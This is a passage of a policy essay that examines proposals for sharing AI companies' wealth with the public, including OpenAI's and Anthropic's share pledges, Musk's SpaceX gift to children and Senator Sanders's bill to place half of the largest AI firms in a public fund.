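The profit cap was also a legal limit, written into the terms on which people invested, but the people who had agreed to it could also agree to drop it. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the cap had made sense when it seemed one company might dominate advanced AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. Competition makes it harder to raise money under a cap, because investors can go to a company without one. But it also makes enormous profits less likely, and without them the cap would have cost investors little.

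### A quarter of the company

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years. The foundation appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, allowed the change after negotiating conditions.

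Leaving out the warrant, it is easy to compare the two arrangements. Let C be the most that investors and employees could receive under the cap, and V the total value to be divided. The nonprofit would get

- under the cap: V − C, or nothing if V is less than C
- with the shares: 26% of V.

Exchanging the cap for shares leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI's value, V, is less than about 1.35 times C, and worse off if it is more. Suppose C is $2 trillion, an invented figure. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $2 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $520 billion from the shares. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $8 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the shares.

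The foundation already had a claim to everything above the cap and accepted the shares in return for giving up that claim, so they are not a gift from OpenAI. Whether 26% was a fair exchange depends mostly on how likely one thinks extreme success is.

The foundation's shares are the only large stake in either company that a charity already owns, but it can't easily spend them because it has to sell shares or receive dividends first. It said in 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no deadline. In March 2026 it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of* (2026). That is less than 1% of what its shares were worth at the restructuring. The money would go to medical research, the economic effects of AI, protection against its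 risks and community programmes.

### A fund for every citizen

The idea of giving the public shares directly came later. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a set of policy proposals on April 6, 2026. One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would hold a broad range of long-term investments in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens.

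The proposals left open who would pay for the fund, so they did not commit OpenAI to anything. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduced them, called them "intentionally early and exploratory" and gave their aim as "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone". It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on these and related ideas.

By June, Fortune (2026) had described a plan, linked to OpenAI and the Trump administration, for AI companies to donate shares to the federal government to start the fund. Industry sources guessed that each company might give between 1% and 5%.

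In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same percentage to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund.

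Split among about 340 million Americans, $42.6 billion is about $125 each. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was raising money at in November, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 each. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, the most that Alaska's legislature may draw from the state's fund, each American would get about $9 a year. Matching gifts from other companies would raise the payment, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, an analysis for investors, found no indication that Anthropic, Google or Meta had agreed to give any. If OpenAI's offer depends on their gifts, any one of them could block it by refusing.

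All these reports describe an offer that is under discussion and binds nobody. If it went ahead, it would give real ownership to the American public only. OpenAI trained its models on text from all over the world, so Americans are neither the same group as the people who contributed nor the whole of humanity.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own plan on October 18, 2026, a month before its shares began trading. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

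At a company value of $1.75 trillion, 5% would be worth $87.5 billion, or about $10.67 for each person alive. Applying the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates to market value would yield slightly more.

The wording leaves room for two ways of counting the increases. Each step could be 50% above the last one, so that the steps compound, or each could equal half of the original baseline. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the company triples in value to $3 trillion. If the steps compound, they fall at $1.5 trillion, $2.25 trillion and $3.375 trillion, and the company has passed two of them. If they are all measured from the baseline, they fall at $1.5 trillion, $2 trillion, $2.5 trillion and $3 trillion, and it has passed four. The fund's stake would be

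- if the steps compound: 5% + (2 × 2%) = 9%, or $270 billion
- if measured from the baseline: 5% + (4 × 2%) = 13%, or $390 billion.

The two readings soon move much further apart:

| Company value, as a multiple of the baseline | Stake if the steps compound | Stake if measured from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |
| 25 | 19% | 101% |

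The fund can't own more than the whole company, so either the steps compound or there is a limit that Anthropic hasn't announced. If they compound, the fund would get about 11% of the $2 trillion that the company gained by tripling. That is more than a flat 5% would bring, but other shareholders would still get the rest.

Much also depends on the baseline, which Anthropic didn't disclose. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, put its value at $1.5 trillion when it listed. If the baseline is the May figure, Anthropic passed the first step on the day it listed, and the board could already raise the stake to 7%. If it is $1.5 trillion, the company has to reach $2.25 trillion before the board can do so. At a value of $1.75 trillion, the extra 2% stake would be worth $35 billion.

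Even after the company passes a step, the board can decline to add the shares. The Windfall Clause would bind a company while the promise still cost little, but Anthropic's board would decide after the shares had risen, when giving away another 2% would cost stockholders the most. The company's legal duty to weigh other people's interests should help directors defend giving the shares, but it doesn't require them to give any.

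### A fund inside the company

The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charitable foundation so that it could give in different ways, such as "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations". It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic will own a fund that owns part of Anthropic. Putting shares into the fund moves no money out of the company until the fund gives them away, or sells them and donates the proceeds. Before then, a later board might be able to change the plan, unless the fund's rules prevent it.

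Those rules were still missing when Anthropic announced the fund. KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, which carries a Reuters report, says the company promised to release details of the governance and valuation steps in the coming months. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic had named no recipients or payment schedule. Limited liability companies also have to disclose less than charitable foundations do. Brian Mittendorf, chair of accounting at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to judge.

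Stockholder approval is probably the smallest uncertainty. Since the listing, one special share has given Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they can give that approval alone if it requires only an ordinary vote.

They have less control over the board. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees have no financial interest in the company, which should make them more willing than investors to approve extra shares for the fund. But they choose their own successors, and the public has no say. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

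Anthropic writes that "given the pace of AI progress, bolder approaches may be needed", and its main example of a use for the fund is helping workers whom AI puts out of work. The translator who lost her clients might therefore get help whether or not her translations were in the training data, but the illustrator whose pictures were in the data would have no claim unless she had lost work too.

### The founders' 80 percent

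Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic says these and other pledges, including those of its employees, bring the total committed to public purposes to roughly 20% of its shares. The fund accounts for 5% of the company, so about three-quarters of that total comes from individuals. If the company were worth $1.75 trillion, the fund would hold $87.5 billion and the individual pledges would be worth about $262.5 billion.

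Anthropic's founders give moral reasons for their pledge. Fortune linked the pledge to the fight against inequality in January 2026. That month, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that wealthy people have an obligation to help address concentrated wealth. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Fortune in June that philanthropy was part of how the co-founders believed the company should be run.

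An obligation that comes from being rich is different from a debt to the people who helped build AI. A founder who had made the same fortune from supermarkets would have the same obligation, and could meet it by paying for malaria treatment or cancer research. Amodei has also suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a universal basic income, according to Fortune. Voters would have a say in who got the tax money, whereas the founders choose who benefits from their pledges.

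Promises to donate personal wealth are usually not binding until the donor signs a contract or hands over the shares. Even if the founders give everything they promised, they could still control the company. Their 50.1% of the vote comes from the special share, which has no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The pledge therefore reduces the concentration of wealth that worries Furendal without reducing the concentration of power.

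### SpaceX shares for children

The day after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk promised every child in America a share in SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns an AI developer. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, put the gift at about $10.8 billion, or roughly 1% of Musk's holdings in the company.

In November Musk doubled his pledge to two SpaceX shares per child, worth about $18 billion in total (Berkowitz (2026), *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). Musk would give one share and SpaceX the other. SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, so its other investors help to pay for the gift, and Musk cannot transfer his shares until June 2027 (Lin (2026), *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*).

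The shares would go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the US government created for children. Each child would get about $255 at November's price. Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*, reports that SpaceX had not said whether unclaimed accounts would count, and no shares had gone out by early December. Almazora (2026), in *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test*, reports that families generally can't refuse the shares or sell them for years.

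Once the children receive the shares, neither Musk nor SpaceX will decide how they spend the money. That gives them more control than they would have over Anthropic's fund. But who receives shares doesn't depend on who contributed to AI. For example, a child born in Texas this year would get two shares, while her grandmother, who has edited Wikipedia since 2005, would get none.

### Five tests

| Pledge | Is it binding? | Who controls the money? | Who benefits? | Does it grow with the gain? | Debt or gift? |
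|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | It was, until the parties replaced it | OpenAI's nonprofit | Causes the nonprofit chose | Took everything above the cap | The nonprofit's right under the company's rules |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Yes, the foundation owns them | The foundation | Causes it chooses | In proportion, and faster if the warrant pays | An exchange for the cap |
| OpenAI's reported 5% | No | A US public fund | Americans | In proportion | Gift |
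| Anthropic's fund | Only with stockholder approval; the extra 2% steps are optional | Anthropic | Nobody named yet | Faster than the company, if the board agrees | Gift, as part of its mission |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | A personal promise | The founders | Causes they choose | In proportion to their own wealth | Gift, from a duty of the rich |
| SpaceX shares | A public promise | The children's accounts | American children | In proportion to the share price | Gift |

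OpenAI's April proposal for a Public Wealth Fund is not in the table because it named no donor or amount. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the strongest on these tests because the company can't simply take the shares back. It is also the only one that began with a legal claim.

### Insurance, publicity and money now

Critics suspect that companies offer the public a small share to avoid having to give up a larger one. The timing gives them some support. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that Altman privately approached Bernie Sanders just after the senator announced his plan for public ownership of half of the largest AI companies. News of OpenAI's 5% offer came days after the government delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. But The Next Web reports that the company and the White House had been discussing a deal for more than a year, so the delay can't have started the talks.

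A government stake could also work as insurance against regulation, even if nobody intended it to. If the US government held $42.6 billion of OpenAI's stock, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund about $4.3 billion. Citizens who received dividends from the fund might also oppose the rule. A stake held by a foundation or a global fund wouldn't give the regulator this conflict of interest. The government could reduce the problem by holding shares in many companies, as Alaska does.

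Other critics see the pledges as publicity. Salvaggio (2026) calls OpenAI's April proposals a "policymercial" and notes that they appeared while the company was under pressure from its approaching stock market listing. The same suspicion applies to Anthropic, which announced its fund eight days before filing its registration statement with the US securities regulator.

Anthropic also had a good reason to announce its plan before the listing. People who bought shares at $83 in November could factor the 5% into what they were willing to pay. If the company had waited until December, the same plan would have taken value from them without warning. Either publicity or fairness to new investors could explain an October announcement, so we can infer little about the motive from the date.

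The best defence of voluntary pledges is that they can deliver money sooner than a law. Congress may never pass a bill to take half of a company's stock, and if it did, courts could delay the law for years. If the bill had less than a one-in-ten chance of success, a guaranteed 5% would be worth more on average than a possible 50%. Donors also don't have to accept that they owe anyone for their writing or research, so the money can arrive before philosophers and courts agree on whether such a debt exists.

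The comparison changes if the gift makes the law less likely. Suppose the bill would take half the stock on top of any gift, and has a 20% chance of passing. The public can then expect 10% of the stock on average. If accepting a 5% gift lowered the bill's chance to 5%, the public could expect only 7.5%, with 5% from the gift and 2.5% from the bill. Nobody knows how large the effect would be, but supporters of a law have a reason to accept gifts only if they come without conditions.

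The promise of early money has produced little so far. The foundation plans to spend $1 billion, about 140,000 times what the Cali Fund collected in its first twenty months. Most of the other sums are shares that nobody has yet handed over.

### Giving and paying back

If a man borrows $100 from one neighbour and gives $200 to a food bank, he has been generous but still owes his neighbour $100. In the same way, a company that owes writers for their work can't settle the debt by curing a disease. The writers may prefer that it cure the disease, but only they can release the company from its debt.

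Unlike a debtor, a donor can choose the recipient, the amount and the date, and can expect some thanks. OpenAI's reported offer and Anthropic's fund both start at 5%, which suggests that the companies chose a round number they could afford. Estimates of what other people had contributed would probably differ between two companies with different models, costs and values.

Whether a gift could also pay off part of a debt depends on why the company owes the debt. Under the principle of fair play, a payment counts if it helps maintain the scheme, whatever the company calls it. Grants for open science or Wikipedia could therefore count, but help for displaced workers would not, however much they needed it. In the invented example used earlier, a developer owed $4 billion a year toward the stock of public knowledge. Anthropic's initial 5%, valued at $87.5 billion, could cover that for about 22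 years.

The argument from common inheritance is harder to satisfy because everyone alive is owed a share. About 4% of them live in the United States, so a fund for American citizens would pay nothing to the rest. Under the argument from social production, the money has to reach contributors, and none of the pledges selects recipients by whether they contributed.

A promise can also create an obligation where none existed. If Anthropic's stockholders approve the fund and the company later cancels it, people could fairly complain that it had broken its word, even if they had contributed nothing to its models. But it would be unclear who could sue. American courts tend to enforce pledges to charities, but Anthropic has promised the shares to a company it owns. Naming an outside charity, or a group of people with a right to payment, would give someone standing to object.

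If a government later imposed a levy on AI companies, it would have to decide whether to credit them for what they had already given. Credit would be fair for shares in a public fund, because the public would already own them. Credit for donations to causes the founders had chosen would be much harder to justify, since taxpayers can normally deduct charitable gifts only from their taxable income, not from the tax itself.

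## The bill to give the American public half of the largest AI companies

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to give half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund for the American public. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026), Sanders met Sam Altman and dismissed a voluntary offer of 5% as an attempt to buy off the public.

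Sarah Polcz, a law professor at UC Davis, helped draft the bill, according to the law school's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*. The idea comes from an article she wrote with another law professor, Jeremy Bearer-Friend, about taxes that companies pay in stock instead of cash.

### How the tax would work

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would issue new shares to the government for free until the government held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. If Anthropic issued these shares and its total value didn't change, a share worth $97.17, its closing price on the first day of trading, would fall to about $48.59.

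The government would get half of every class of share, so founders couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment that go into them, or advanced robots. Only models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train would count. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off, and the tax would fall only on the AI part. The Next Web notes that this would disrupt Elon Musk's merger of his AI company, xAI, into SpaceX.

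Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would pick them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. Its five goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it appointed could pursue these goals at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. Half of the votes would let the commission block a decision that needs a majority, but not pass one on its own.

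### A thousand dollars a year

Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives the main estimate. The fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year:

- annual payout = 5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion
- for each American = $350 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,029
- for each person alive = $350 billion ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ $43.

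The arithmetic is right, but the $7 trillion is uncertain. The Washington Examiner column *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* values half of the top seven AI companies at only $2.5 trillion, a stake that would pay each American about $368 a year. The two estimates probably count different companies. At November's valuations, half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI are together worth $1.5 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and data centre owners.

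The source of the cash is also unclear. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points out that technology companies pay their shareholders very little and reinvest most of their profits. If the fund relied on dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. That is more than six times the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter pace.

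If the fund instead sold 5% of its shares every year, it would lose its half of the votes in the first year and own only about 30% of each company after ten years. Cameron concludes that the government can't keep control through its shares while also spending their value. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, which protects the votes but leaves the $1,000 without a reliable source.

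The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's value, less running costs, on direct payments and on things like health care and housing. It does not guarantee a payment, because lawmakers would decide how much to spend and on what, as they do in Alaska.

### Stolen work and a public resource

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed for The New York Times, gives two reasons why the public should share in AI's gains. One is about theft:

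1. AI companies trained their models on the creative work of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment.
2. Taking people's work in this way is essentially stealing it.
3. People who steal something owe it, or its value, to those they took it from.
4. Therefore AI companies owe those millions of people.

The other is about ownership:

1. The public should get a share of any wealth that comes from a public resource.
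2. The accumulated knowledge, creativity and labour of mankind is a public resource, "far more valuable than oil".
3. AI companies generate wealth from it.
4. Therefore the public should get a share of that wealth.

The argument about theft needs its third step, which Sanders doesn't state. He presents the two arguments as one, although they support paying different people. Suppose someone steals a woman's bicycle and rents it out. She has a claim to the bicycle, and perhaps to the rent, and dividing the rent equally among everyone in her town would not repay her. If the bicycle had belonged to the town, everyone there, including her, would have an equal claim to the rent.

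In the same way, a novelist whose books a company copied has a claim that her neighbour, who has never published anything, does not. Both would get about $1,029 under the bill if the estimates held. A novelist in Nigeria would get nothing, even if the company had copied all of her books.

Both arguments could still be sound, because a model is trained on some material that belongs to particular people, such as novels, and some that belongs to nobody in particular, such as the language they are written in. But then the companies would owe authors for their novels and everyone for the shared material, and paying everyone the same amount couldn't settle both debts.

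The theft argument also depends on identifying the victims. Sanders's op-ed puts their number at "millions", his press release at "tens of millions" and the bill at "hundreds of millions", which suggests that none of these figures comes from a count. The argument has had mixed success in court, since the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* objected to the pirated copies but not to the training. And it doesn't explain why the tax should fall on chipmakers, which didn't copy anyone's books, or on robot makers.

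The ownership argument doesn't need a list, but it holds only if the public owns knowledge the way Alaska owned its oil. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports the same objection from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Sanders wrote in his op-ed that companies build AI on a public resource. The bill goes further, and its findings describe AI itself as "a public resource". By comparison, the state of Alaska owns its oil but doesn't claim to own the refineries that process it.

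Neither argument explains why the share should be 50%. A court would base compensation on what each creator had lost, and a landowner would negotiate a royalty. Taking half of the stock makes more sense as a way to get control, since it gives the government enough votes to block a company's decisions. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz also emphasise AI's future effects, expecting it to move a vast amount of wealth from workers to shareholders. That would be a reason to tax the companies even if they owed nothing for the past.

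### From humanity to Americans

The bill's findings state that AI is built on the knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the money would go to people in the United States.

Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If humanity owned half of the AI companies in equal shares, Americans would be entitled to about $14.5 billion of the $350 billion a year, or $43 each. The other $335.5 billion would belong to people elsewhere. If the United States kept that money, it would be taking a common resource and keeping the proceeds, as Sanders accuses the companies of doing.

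A practical defence of the bill is that no world government exists to collect the money, while Congress can tax companies based in the United States. Other countries can tax their own AI companies, but the most valuable ones are in a few countries. Malawi has none worth taxing, so the farmer there would still get nothing, although the argument gives him the same claim as anyone in Texas. The United States could also send part of the money abroad. If it kept half of the payout, each American would get about $515, and everyone else would get about $22.

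A better defence of the bill rests on Americans' own claims rather than humanity's. American taxpayers paid for much of the research behind AI and for the education of many of its engineers. They also live with the data centres and may lose jobs to the products. A government has a particular duty to look after its own people, and it doesn't usually need other countries' permission to tax companies under its laws and spend the money at home, as the United States does with income tax.

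This is a good defence of a national fund, and it would justify paying only Americans. But it makes the bill an ordinary tax, whose proper rate depends on what Americans need and how the tax affects the economy. The size of humanity's contribution can't then justify taking half of the stock, because most of that contribution came from people who would receive nothing.

### Would anyone still invest?

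Economists often say that a tax on existing wealth does little damage if it is unexpected and never repeated, because nobody can go back and invest less. The Hoover Institution essay warns that investors would not see the bill as a one-time tax. Once a government has taken half of one industry's stock, investors may invest less or somewhere else.

The bill would keep taking stock, because new companies would owe the tax once their AI sales passed $200 million. An investor who needs a tenfold return on successful start-ups to make up for the failures would need a twentyfold return if the government took half of each success. Since a company would owe half its stock as soon as it passed the $200 million limit, some companies would probably stop growing or sell themselves just before reaching it.

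Sanders calls the tax "one-time", but it would also apply whenever a company that had already paid it issued more shares. For each new share that went to an investor or employee, the company would have to give another to the fund. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after paying the tax, and it raises $20 billion by selling new shares at a fair price:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | $100 billion | $110 billion |
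| Earlier private shareholders | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| New investors | – | $20 billion |
| Whole company | $200 billion | $220 billion |

The fund has gained $10 billion without contributing anything, and the earlier shareholders have lost the same amount. In effect, they pay 50 cents for every dollar the company raises. This would be a heavy burden for companies such as OpenAI, which loses money and depends on investors. They would have a strong reason to borrow instead, since loans wouldn't trigger the tax, but heavy borrowing would make them more likely to fail.

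Supporters can reply that the leading companies have attracted far more money than they needed, and that AI investors stand to make so much that many would accept half the gains. They can also point to Norway, where oil companies keep drilling despite heavy taxes. But Norway shares the companies' costs through tax deductions, whereas the Sanders fund would share the gains from investment without paying any of the costs.

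A company would find it hard to escape the bill by moving abroad. The bill would still treat it as American if its old shareholders kept most of the stock, or if its managers and a quarter of its staff stayed in the United States. That rule wouldn't stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

Sanders might also accept less investment, since he wants the public to be able to "slow it down". In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed another bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). There may be good reasons to slow AI down, but doing so would shrink the dividend, because the $7 trillion is what investors would pay for companies they expect to grow fast.

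The concern about future investment seems to me the most serious part of this objection, but Congress could address much of it by dropping the tax on later share issues and exempting enough stock to give investors a normal return on their money. The tax would then fall mainly on the windfall, but it would raise less.

### Owner and regulator

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's worry about concentrated power but oppose his solution. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that a government that owns half of a company will want it to make money, and so will be tempted to relax regulations, tolerate the mistreatment of workers and users, and keep out competitors. They think some AI billionaires welcome public ownership for this reason, expecting to gain more from favourable policies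 than they give up in stock.

The temptation would be far larger than with the 5% stake OpenAI reportedly offered. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by a tenth would take $700 billion from a $7 trillion fund and cost each American about $103 a year.

To prevent this, the bill instructs the fund's directors to put public safety ahead of profit. That helps inside the companies, but it doesn't bind members of Congress, who write the safety rules and answer to voters waiting for their payments.

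Still, a government that taxes profits also gains when companies make more money. Sanders and Schneier support taxing data centres' energy use, which would give the government a reason to welcome more data centres. But the conflict of interest is much worse when the public owns half of a few companies than when it collects a modest tax from all of them.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property". He also warned that nationalising AI would speed up the merging of state and corporate power, and that direct ownership could lead to a system of surveillance and social credit, according to 鲍 in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*. A government can spy on people without owning an AI company, and the seven commissioners would not take orders from the president. But a company can refuse a government request more easily when the government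 doesn't hold half of its votes.

Americans have had this argument before. According to the Hoover essay, the Social Security Act of 1935 would have built up large reserves, and policymakers debated investing them in private stocks and bonds. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, worried that this would concentrate too much power in Washington, and some New Deal supporters agreed. The compromise allowed the reserves to hold only special government securities.

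The essay's best example of a solution is Canada's public pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion. An independent process selects its directors for their expertise, and changing its governing law takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. But Congress could change the American commission's rules by passing another law. The commission would also have to balance five goals, which would give politicians more to argue about than they would have with a fund that only has to earn a good return.

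Others think public influence is the purpose of public ownership. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. The US government already has many such stakes. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total. The Sanders fund would be about 260 times as large.

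### If the shares fall

Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly twenty years, asks what would happen if AI companies turned out to be unprofitable and their shares fell. Sanders's office answers that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses.

That is only partly true. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, so it couldn't lose money it had put in, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company. But the fund would own half of the companies, so it would bear half of any fall in their value. If their value halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the yearly payment would drop from about $1,029 to $515. That would hurt people who had come to rely on the payment.

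Most large funds limit this risk by owning many kinds of assets, as Alaska's does. The Sanders fund would start with shares in a single industry, and it couldn't easily diversify without giving up its votes. The tax might also lower the price of those shares. Cameron doubts that the companies would still be worth as much after the government had taken half of them to slow them down.

### A simpler tax

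Sanders and Schneier would pursue the fund's two aims separately. To share the money, they would use taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use. To influence the technology, they propose a "public option", meaning AI models that public institutions build and run. Private companies would have to match or beat these models to win customers. Sanders and Schneier's example is Apertus, a Swiss model that researchers trained on appropriately licensed data using public supercomputers. They admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance, but they rate it far higher on transparency and respect for copyright.

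This plan avoids most of the trouble with ownership and would be easier to run. But ordinary taxes would miss most of the gains so far, which are in share prices rather than profits. An energy tax would charge a struggling company as much as a thriving one if they used the same amount of electricity. A tax paid in stock reaches the gains in share prices without requiring the company to pay cash.

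Congress could keep that advantage by taking a smaller stake in non-voting shares, with no board seats. It would then have to pursue Senator Sanders's aim of public control through regulation.

### Tax or taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the plan would violate this rule.

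Defenders of the bill could call it a tax, which the government doesn't have to compensate people for. Congress can set very high tax rates, and courts rarely object. But this tax would take property directly, without giving the company the option to pay in cash. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. A defender could answer that the growers lost raisins they already had, while AI companies would issue new shares and their investors would keep the old ones. But those old shares would then represent half as large a stake in the company.

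The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which is almost impossible to do with a tax on stock. The bill calls its tax an excise on "AI activity", which would be exempt from this requirement, but a court would look at how the tax works as well as at its name. No one can be sure how the Supreme Court would decide, since Congress has never passed a tax like this one.

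The argument about ownership wouldn't help in court. Collecting the shares would not be a taking if the public already owned half of the companies, but a judge would ask for legal title, and nobody has legal title to human knowledge.

### South Korea and Britain

In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, suggested a "citizen dividend" from the excess profits of the AI industry. The Korean chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix had risen to values of around a trillion dollars, and Kim wrote that the country had a rare chance to become the first to return such profits to its people. The proposal is close to a charge on windfall profits, and Kim justified it by the country's good fortune, not by the use of anyone's training data. Korean shares fell by as much as 5%, and officials hurried to explain that he didn't mean a windfall tax on companies. The fall shows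 how quickly investors react to the idea of sharing profits, but it doesn't show that companies would build fewer chips.

Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, wants Britain to ask companies for a share before helping them. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take part of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value. Britain could offer electricity, among other things. About 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to the grid, and Microsoft has received connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up some shares to get power several years sooner.

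Byrne's claim is narrower than Senator Sanders's and much easier to defend. The British state would supply something specific that it controls, and the company would agree to the price beforehand, as oil companies did in Alaska. Paying the proceeds to people in Britain would make sense, because they would have provided the asset. But the fund would collect nothing for the writing and research companies have already used, and it would work only where the government had something companies needed.

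### Public opinion and the next Congress

News outlets reported in July 2026 that 69% of Americans would make AI companies hand over half of their stock. The figure comes from *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling company Verasight conducted between June 18 and 29 and published itself. The margin of error is 2.8 percentage points.

Respondents saw one of two versions of the question at random. One asked about proposed legislation to make the companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and 69% supported it, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. The other version named Sanders as the author, and support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. About half of the sample answered each version, so the five-point difference in overall support could be due to chance.

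Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes the version of the survey question that names Sanders. That version doesn't mention lower investment, government directors or shareholders' losses, and support might fall if people heard those objections first. The survey also doesn't show whether respondents think the companies owe a debt, since someone could support the transfer because they fear for their job or want the money. Not all respondents trusted the government with AI. When asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

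The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it there in August. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders will have to introduce it again. Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, but many of them may not want to take half of an industry's stock, and President Trump could veto the bill.

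Trump is open to government stakes in principle. In June he told reporters that the American public could become partners in the leading AI companies, and when Time magazine asked him in October about taking a share, he answered, "I might." His model seems to be the government's agreement to take up to 10% of the chipmaker Intel.
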